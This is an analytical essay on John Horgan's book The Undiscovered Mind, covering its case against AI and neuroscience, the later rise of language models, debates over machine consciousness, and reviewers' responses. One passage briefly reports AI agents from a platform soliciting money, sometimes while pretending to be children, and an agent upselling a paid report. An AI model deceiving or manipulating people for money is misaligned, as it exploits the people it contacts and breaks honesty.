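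Horgan also blames the neglect of emotion, which he calls "crucial to human cognition and creativity". Lehrman names researchers' disdain for emotion as an important reason for failure. The idea has some support in people, since certain patients with damage to the front of the brain reason normally on tests but make disastrous decisions in their own lives, apparently because they no longer feel much about the consequences. But this doesn't show that a machine needs emotions, and Deep Blue played chess well without them.

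Horgan claims only that attempts to match even the brain of an animal or a child had made little progress, whereas Lehrman writes in summary that they had "failed utterly". In the book's closing chapter, Horgan writes that it is always possible that scientists will build machines that equal and surpass us in intelligence. He rejects the belief, which he attributes to optimists, that this is inevitable.

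Two artificial intelligence researchers responded to the book. Jacques Guy complained in Times Higher Education that the chapter left out a comparison he considered essential, between neuroscientists and hackers who take an unfamiliar computer apart to learn how it works. Stan Franklin's comment *Sense and Nonsense* (2001) replied to Horgan's own summary of the book in the journal *Brain and Mind*. Franklin had designed software agents around global workspace theory, which describes consciousness as broadcasting across the brain. He started from a theory of the mind and built a machine to fit it, unlike the engineers whose programs eventually acquired something like common sense.

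### Learning from text

Erik Larson worked on the older approach in the early 2000s at Cycorp, one of the first companies to try to give computers general common-sense knowledge. In 2021 he published a skeptical book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He spoke in October 2023 at Stevens Institute of Technology, where Horgan teaches, and Horgan summarized the talk in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023).

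Larson illustrates common sense with a wet street. You infer that it has been raining, though a water tanker may have spilled its load, children may have been playing with water guns, or a car may have hit a fire hydrant. To choose the most likely cause, you have to know what water is, where it comes from and how it behaves. Larson had assumed that programmers would need to put all this knowledge into the computer, which was slow work but seemed unavoidable.

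Language models such as ChatGPT acquire it differently. Engineers feed the program enormous amounts of text and have it predict how each passage continues. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the correct continuation more likely. People often write about rain and hydrants, so a program that gets good at predicting their sentences picks up much of what they know about wet streets. Nobody enters the facts or the rules of grammar one by one. Larson conceded that ChatGPT had overcome language problems he had not expected anyone to solve soon.

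This undercuts the connection that Horgan drew between understanding the mind and building one. The engineers behind ChatGPT used a learning procedure and a great deal of text and computing power, without having closed the explanatory gap or solved the Humpty Dumpty dilemma. Brain science did contribute to the research that led there. The perceptron, a learning program of the 1950s, imitated a rough idea of how neurons work, and Horgan (2026), in *Okay, AI Is Cool. But I Still Loathe It*, notes that early researchers were trying to copy how they thought brains think. But a simplified neuron is not a theory of memory or reasoning. The perceptron was about forty years old when Horgan's book came out, so the research that would lead to ChatGPT was already under way, though few people expected it to produce a machine that could hold a conversation.

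The resulting systems still learn and reason very differently from humans, according to a speaker on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. The speaker adds that some cognitive scientists want artificial intelligence researchers to adopt experimental methods from the study of young children and animals. The difference matters for the word "replication" in Horgan's subtitle, because engineers have reproduced much of what a mind can do but not how it does it. Nobody could confirm that they had reproduced how the mind works without the theory of the mind that Horgan said was missing.

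### Which doubts have been overtaken

By late 2026 the objection that programs could do only one thing was out of date. A single general-purpose model can explain a contract, discuss a poem and complete a programming job that would take an expert a day or more. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, so Simon and Newell's second prediction has clearly come true, though about half a century late.

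Later progress has also mostly answered the objection about common sense. Horgan visited Minsky in 1993 for *The End of Science* and reposted the profile as *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026). Minsky told him that people have many ways of dealing with even a simple problem, and that he could not get this across to his colleagues. If your television stops working, you check whether it is plugged in, perhaps slap it, and if that fails, look for somebody to repair it. In July 2026 Horgan described how his son had asked ChatGPT about a broken dump truck. It suggested three fixes, and the first one worked. This is only one anecdote, but people now use chatbots for such questions every day, and no program in 1999 could have made a useful attempt at them.

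Larson's main objection in 2023 was that ChatGPT was unreliable. It sometimes invented causal links between unrelated events, and nobody could predict which questions it would get wrong. He called this flaw "fatal" and thought the whole approach was probably a dead end. He also said that ChatGPT was almost worthless for reasoning about current events, because its data stopped in January 2022. That complaint was already going out of date, because Microsoft had connected ChatGPT to its search engine the month before, as Larson told Horgan after the talk.

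An email that Horgan received in September 2026 shows how far AI had advanced since his book. It came from "Wren", an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and concerned a column he had written about a 2023 study of whether science was becoming less disruptive. Horgan reproduces it in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026). The agent had found and summarized two papers from the previous month, one by critics of the study and one by its defenders. It noted that a news site attributed 93% of the decline in the largest dataset to flaws in the data, while the abstract in *Nature* attributed only "a part" to them. As a careful human fact-checker would have done, the agent added that it had read only the text outside the paywall and so would not judge who was right.

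Horgan was impressed by the fact-checking, but the email offered him a longer report for $30, and he found a news story about agents from the same platform begging for money, sometimes while pretending to be children. Language models still produce false statements that sound confident. Larson was right that people cannot simply trust these models, but he was wrong to think their unreliability would stop them from doing difficult and useful work.

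Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field whom Horgan quoted in 2020, complained that machines need far more data than people do to learn a task, and that remains true. Horgan's most careful claim, that success was not inevitable, also still holds, because something can happen without having been inevitable.

### Horgan's view from 2020 to 2026

Horgan did not always keep to that careful claim. In the book he allowed that machines might equal our intelligence, but in his December 2020 column for Scientific American he wrote that they would never equal it, let alone surpass it, and added, "That's my guess, and my hope."

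Most of the evidence in the column was about exaggeration. A team at Google Health had reported that its program diagnosed breast cancer better than people did, and critics objected that the team had not released enough detail for anyone to check the claim. One review found that only 15% of artificial intelligence studies shared their code. An analyst who looked at 40 start-ups judged that many were less valuable to society than the hype suggested. These were good reasons to distrust particular claims, but they did not show what machines could never do, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years after the column appeared.

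In 2023 Horgan tried a chatbot called Pi, on the advice of the writer Robert Wright, and published excerpts in *Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?* He told Pi that it explained quantum mechanics better than the human experts he knew. But when he had asked why physicists use both matrices and differential equations, Pi had said they do different jobs, missing the main point that they are two equivalent ways of writing the same theory. Horgan was still learning the mathematics and did not object, which illustrates Larson's worry about reliability.

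Pi also told Horgan that it had no body or emotions, and he was struck by its apparent awareness of its own lack of awareness. Such statements are weak evidence about what, if anything, a chatbot experiences. In a later conversation, Pi told him that it enjoyed helping people talk through their feelings, which contradicts its earlier claim to have no emotions. A program trained on human writing and designed to be friendly could produce both statements whether or not it felt anything.

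In *An AI-Hater Tries to Learn the Math That Underlies AI* (June 2026), Horgan described the explosion of AI as the biggest science story of his career. A month later he wrote that researchers trying to replicate human intelligence had "solved one seemingly insurmountable problem after another." This is close to the opposite of what he had concluded in *The Undiscovered Mind*, which he did not mention. He was still hostile to AI, but now because he feared that rich and powerful people would use it to become richer and more powerful at everyone else's expense. He dismissed the idea that superintelligent machines might destroy us as science fiction, without argument. His 2020 prediction is a reason for caution about his sense of what machines will never do.

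### Whether a machine without a body can feel

In *Does AI Get Horny?* (October 2026), Horgan sets a new limit on AI. He grants that AIs can perceive, analyze, converse and decide, but denies that they can feel. He begins with a woman who fell in love with a chatbot and spent up to 50 hours a week talking to it, and argues that it could not love her back. Natural selection gave people emotions because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and emotions come with physical effects, such as blushing from shame. He thinks consciousness has the same origin. AIs did not evolve and have no bodies, so he concludes that being Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is like nothing.

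The argument from evolution is too broad. Natural selection also gave people perception, language and the ability to make decisions, and Horgan accepts that machines now have versions of all three without having evolved. How people acquired an ability does not settle whether something else can acquire it another way. Horgan does not show that feeling differs from conversation in this respect, as his argument requires.

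He also says that consciousness survived because it gives some evolutionary advantage, which means it must help conscious creatures do something. But he says that machines decide and converse, and insists that they are not conscious, so he needs to say what consciousness helps people do that unconscious machines cannot.

His point about bodies is more promising, though blushing is a poor example, because a person whose face cannot redden may still feel ashamed. The psychologist William James gave it a better basis in 1884, when he argued that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, such as a pounding heart. If James was right, a program without a body has no such changes to perceive, and giving a robot a face that turns red would not help. But this would rule out emotions more clearly than it would rule out all experience, since seeing the color red does not obviously depend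 on a pounding heart.

David Chalmers takes the opposite view. According to Horgan, Chalmers and others think that language models might soon be conscious, if they are not already. Chalmers has argued since the 1990s that consciousness depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave as before throughout, and would keep reporting bright colors and sharp pains. If consciousness depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without the person noticing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe.

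If Chalmers's argument works, a machine could be conscious without having evolved. But the machine he imagines copies the organization of a human brain in full detail, and a language model does not, so the argument does not show that any existing chatbot is conscious.

Horgan's certainty also conflicts with what he wrote in July, when he called the debate over machine consciousness "irresolvable". He gave the same reason as in his 1999 book, that nobody has access to anyone else's experience. If that is right, neither he nor Chalmers can know whether Claude feels anything. In October he admitted that his claims were debatable, and said he was limiting himself to human desire partly so that nobody would turn his own argument against him.

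His explanation of why people believe in a chatbot's affection is more convincing. We automatically attribute feelings to anything that talks like us, and he says the designers of language models take advantage of this habit. A model trained on human writing will produce loving sentences whether or not it loves anyone, so the sentences are poor evidence that it does.

The claims about evolution and bodies were new for Horgan, but emotion was already part of his case against artificial intelligence in 1999. He then treated emotion as necessary for thinking, and its neglect as one reason the machines were failing. He now accepts that machines can analyze and decide without feeling anything. He even suggests that a lack of emotion could sometimes be useful. Robot soldiers might be less likely to slaughter civilians if they feel no fear or rage, and AI therapists might give better advice if they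 are never irritated or bored.

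## The general argument and how critics received it

In the closing chapter of *The Undiscovered Mind*, Horgan turns from the failures of mind-science to what it can hope to achieve. He starts with Francis Crick's claim that a person's joys, memories and free will are "no more than the behavior of a vast assembly of nerve cells". Horgan agrees in a sense, but says that explaining the mind by neurons has brought little more insight than explaining it by quarks and electrons. He makes the same criticism of researchers who reduce people to packs of genes, evolutionary adaptations, computational devices or sexual neuroses, descriptions he considers defensible but inadequate.

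### The limits of reductionism

To explain why, Horgan turns to Philip Anderson, the physicist who coined "Horganism". In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that scientists can work upward from them to predict how complicated things will behave. He argued that each level of nature needs new laws and concepts, so "Psychology is not applied biology".

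This is a good argument against expecting neurons alone to explain the mind, but it gives little support to pessimism, as Anderson's own branch of physics shows. In 1911 physicists found that some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. They could not deduce this from the behavior of single electrons, and explained it only in 1957, using the new idea that electrons in a cold metal form pairs. If psychology is also a level of its own, it may have its own laws to find. Horgan faults neuroscience for lacking one principle that unites everything from receptors to reasoning, but in that case the lack is roughly what we should expect.

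Some of the scientists Horgan interviewed were waiting for a genius. "It has happened," the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner told him. "It will happen." Eric Kandel expected much the same. Horgan calls this a myth. He borrows the science writer James Gleick's argument that so many brilliant scientists are now alive that no one of them can easily stand out, and adds that they have less left to discover because Newton, Darwin and Einstein solved the easy problems.

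That addition fits physics better than the study of the mind. Gravity has already been discovered, but by Horgan's own account nobody has made a comparable discovery about the mind, so any such discovery is still to be made. His better reason is that Freud could build a unified theory because scientists of his day knew so little, whereas anyone trying now must reconcile an "astronomical number of findings", many of them contradictory. But findings also help a theorist by ruling out wrong answers. Darwin developed his theory even though he had far more facts about plants and animals to deal with than Aristotle did.

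### Fusion, cancer and the evidence of past failure

The optimists Horgan describes believe that effort, money and time will make success inevitable. He answers with the example of nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Physicists knew its basic principles by the 1930s and had designed bombs based on them by the late 1940s. They expected cheap, clean power plants to follow, but none did, and by 1999, he writes, even die-hard enthusiasts were starting to see that none probably ever would. He thinks cancer is a closer comparison, because nobody will give up on a cure. In *A Talk by John Horgan*, he puts US spending on cancer research since 1971 at more than $30 billion. Scientists had learned a great deal about how cancers arise, but had not found a cure.

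Horgan's fusion example still holds, except for what he said about the enthusiasts, who have since raised billions of dollars. No power plant yet sells electricity from fusion. In December 2022 an experiment in California released about 3 megajoules of energy from 2 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Horgan's comparison with cancer has turned out to be more hopeful than he intended. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third because of less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. In 2001 US regulators approved imatinib, a pill that blocks the abnormal protein that causes one kind of leukemia, and most patients with that disease now live for many years. The drug came from the kind of knowledge about causes that Horgan thought had yielded too little. There is still no single cure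 for cancer, but it is many diseases, and doctors have made progress against them separately.

A single counterexample, such as fusion, is enough to refute the belief that effort and money make success inevitable. But Horgan picked his examples because they were failures, so they provide little evidence about how likely success is. An optimist could cite the success of heavier-than-air flight in reply.

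A long record of failure is some evidence that failure will continue, and a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough measure of how strong that evidence is. Suppose the chance of success is the same every year, and we initially know nothing about its size. After *n* years of failure, the chance of succeeding within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If a century of research has not explained the mind, the chance of success is about 1% for the following year but about 50% for the following century. The rule is crude, because new instruments and methods change the odds. Even so, a record like the one Horgan describes is much better evidence about the next few years than about the next hundred.

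### Slow progress or an impossible task

The book's best-supported claim is that progress had been slow. As part of the evidence, Horgan cites in his first chapter three psychologists who in 1998 searched the four most influential journals in their field for references to neuroscience. They found hardly any, despite the boom in brain research. If neuroscientists had been explaining thought and behavior, psychologists would have had good reason to cite them.

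It is harder to show that progress will stay slow. Horgan points to the brain's complexity and the differences between individual brains. These will last, but how much they hold researchers back depends on their tools and methods. In artificial intelligence, the slow progress he described ended within 25 years, although the brain was no less complex.

Horgan mostly avoids the stronger claim that the mind cannot be explained. In the closing chapter he writes that scientists may yet solve the mind-body problem and should never accept defeat. But he states in his subtitle that the brain defies explanation, and according to Mars Hill Audio (2000), he said in an interview that a unified theory of the mind was probably impossible, though treatments might improve. Lehrman goes further and interprets him as concluding that natural science alone can never explain consciousness, mental illness or the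 basic nature of the mind.

A record of slow progress could not establish that. It would take an argument from principle, such as Joseph Levine's, which covers only conscious experience. Lehrman also argues from principle. He thinks people live by "shoulds", the moral and social codes that language makes possible, and that natural science deals only with what is. But researchers can study which codes people follow, and what happens to people when the codes conflict, without deciding which codes are right.

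### Engineers and hopeful skepticism

If no unified theory is coming, mind-scientists need another aim. Gardner and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had suggested treating their work as partly literary, and Horgan admires the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wrote vivid portraits of his patients and left the theories to others. But he warns that case histories can mislead, as Freud's did, and that few scientists can write like Sacks. He suggests that they think of themselves as engineers and look for anything that helps with the problem at hand. Particle physicists had dismissed other people's science as "engineering", which was partly why Anderson wrote his essay, but Horgan uses the word as a recommendation.

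The advice is sensible, but it changes the standard by which we should judge the field. An engineer is satisfied with a drug that helps some patients, or with one of Joseph LeDoux's "little theories". If researchers are no longer seeking a unified theory, its absence doesn't count against them, and much of the work that disappointed Horgan looks better.

Horgan advises everyone else to be hopeful skeptics, who remember how often mind-science has misled us and how little it has accomplished but stay open to real advances. He borrows a warning from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin about "terrible simplifiers", despotic leaders driven by one all-embracing vision, and says that our desire for answers and cures gives them their power.

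The history of psychiatry gives Horgan good reason for his warning. Lehrman lists some of the treatments Horgan describes, including deliberately induced fevers, insulin comas, and lobotomy, an operation that damages the frontal lobes. Surgeons had performed about 40,000 lobotomies in the United States by the mid-1960s. Demanding controlled trials first might have spared many of those patients. But we still need trials to decide which new treatment to believe in, because hopeful skepticism is not enough to identify it.

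### Jacques Guy's objections

Jacques Guy argued in Times Higher Education that the whole book rested on a single fallacy. Early in the book, Horgan writes that a century of research has produced nothing powerful enough to dispose of Freud for good. He thinks that if psychoanalysis is like phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, then so are its would-be successors. Guy countered that a century of research on evolution has not disposed of creationism either, and that it would be silly to conclude that Darwin's theory is no better than creationism.

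Guy is right that Horgan's conclusion does not follow, since an old theory can keep its followers for reasons unrelated to the quality of its rivals. But it matters who the followers are. Creationism survives mainly outside biology, whereas Horgan found admirers of Freud among leading brain researchers, including Gerald Edelman, a Nobel prize-winner, and Floyd Bloom, the editor of *Science*. If biologists of that rank defended creationism, outsiders would have some reason to wonder about evolution.

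Even so, these admirers support Horgan's argument less than he thinks. Susan Greenfield of Oxford valued Freud more as a pioneer than for his specific theories, and Kandel wanted researchers to find out whether psychoanalysis works at all. Both could hold these views without believing that neuroscience was no better than psychoanalysis.

Guy also accuses Horgan of turning the people he met into caricatures, "painted puppets in Horgan's mystery play". Horgan does describe people's appearance, including Patricia Goldman-Rakic's earrings and the Freud critic Frederick Crews arriving at a meeting "dressed like an executioner". A psychiatrist who reviewed the book found the descriptions snide and eventually tiresome, but recognized Horgan's accounts of two conferences, the one in Tucson and one about Freud at Yale. Horgan also printed Goldman-Rakic's retort that the explanatory gap was in his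 own head, which a caricaturist would probably have left out. The portraits can be unkind, but that isn't evidence that he misreported what people told him.

Several of Guy's smaller complaints are wrong or trivial. He says that the chapters on talk therapy and drugs contain "not one set of figures or statistics", but they give percentages for schizophrenia patients on medication and a figure of eight in 100 for shock treatment. He accuses Horgan of misreading the philosopher Karl Popper as saying that all knowledge is provisional, though Popper did hold that scientific knowledge is always conjectural. He is right that "bell curve" does not just mean a graph of IQ scores, but this does not affect Horgan's argument.

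Guy ends by calling neuroscience a craft, as statistics was when it served gamblers, and says it is absurd to suggest that neuroscientists can never become real scientists. His craftsmen resemble Horgan's engineers, but the two men disagree about whether the craft will become a science. The example of statistics shows only that it could.

### Other reviewers

Most reviewers in the general press liked the book. Salon found the main argument convincing but the treatment of each science "once-over-lightly". Publishers Weekly called Horgan's style "light but never shallow", and BookPage enjoyed his "swashbuckling path" through the field. The publisher's page also quotes praise from the psychiatrist Walter Brown, who was not a neutral judge because Horgan had reported his proposal to prescribe placebos.

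Kirkus Reviews (1999) thought Horgan had more questions than answers, but did not think he was attacking the professions for fun. It noted that he lists the help he would seek if he became seriously depressed. Guy mocked the same passage, in which Horgan says he might try shock treatment as a last resort, because "hope itself can heal", and would try to forget that most patients relapse within four months. The passage is odd but consistent with his view that much of the healing comes from belief.

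The science writer Ann Finkbeiner, in The Wilson Quarterly, admired the writing and the research but did not trust Horgan's conclusions. He had promised a mixture of hope and skepticism, but she found plenty of grounds for skepticism "and none for hope". She suspected that he had found limits to mind-science because he had set out to find them. Horgan had invited this suspicion by telling a literary agent who asked about the book's positive message, "I don't do upside." Someone who looks for failures can still find real ones, so her suspicion justifies checking his evidence but not dismissing it.

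*Publishers Weekly* thought the book ended optimistically, but Finkbeiner's reading is closer to the text. In the last pages, Horgan recalls trying on goggles and headphones that surrounded him with pulsing colors and tones. He felt he was about to understand everything, until his companions' laughter brought him back. The chapter also names advances that scientists might make, but his account of a revelation that never came gives no reason to expect them.

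In the theosophical magazine *Sunrise*, I. M. Oderberg criticized the book from the opposite direction, calling Horgan biased because he trusted only physical science and took the mind to be a by-product of the brain. Oderberg's description of Horgan's views is fair, and it is a useful correction for anyone who reads the book as a defense of the soul.

### The symposium in *Brain and Mind*

Academic journals also discussed the book. Levitt (2000) reviewed it for *Philosophy of Science* in *John Horgan, The Undiscovered Mind*, and a year later *Brain and Mind* published a symposium on it. Bickle (2001) introduced the symposium in *Book Symposium on John Horgan's The Undiscovered Mind*, and Horgan contributed an eleven-page summary of the book. The commentators included Stan Franklin and two philosophers, Hardcastle (2001), in *A View from Within*, and Symons (2001), in *What Can Neuroscience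 Explain?*. Horgan (2001) replied in the seven-page *John Horgan Responds*.

Symons cites Levine's paper on the explanatory gap and the work of the psychologist Anne Treisman, which bears directly on the Humpty Dumpty dilemma. Treisman found that people who glimpse several colored shapes sometimes see the right colors on the wrong shapes. She proposed that we normally join an object's features by paying attention to it. Well before 1999, psychologists therefore had at least a partial account of how the mind combines the features of a red ball, though not of how neurons do it.

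Horgan has kept to his general argument. Ten years after *The End of Science*, he wrote in *The Final Frontier* that the limits of science were more visible than ever. In his Edge essay *In Defense of Common Sense*, he bases his doubts about grand unified theories of the mind on common sense and "a little historical perspective." The history is relevant because so many of these theories have failed, but common sense is a poor guide. It would also have rejected quantum mechanics, which Horgan counts among the deepest discoveries in science.
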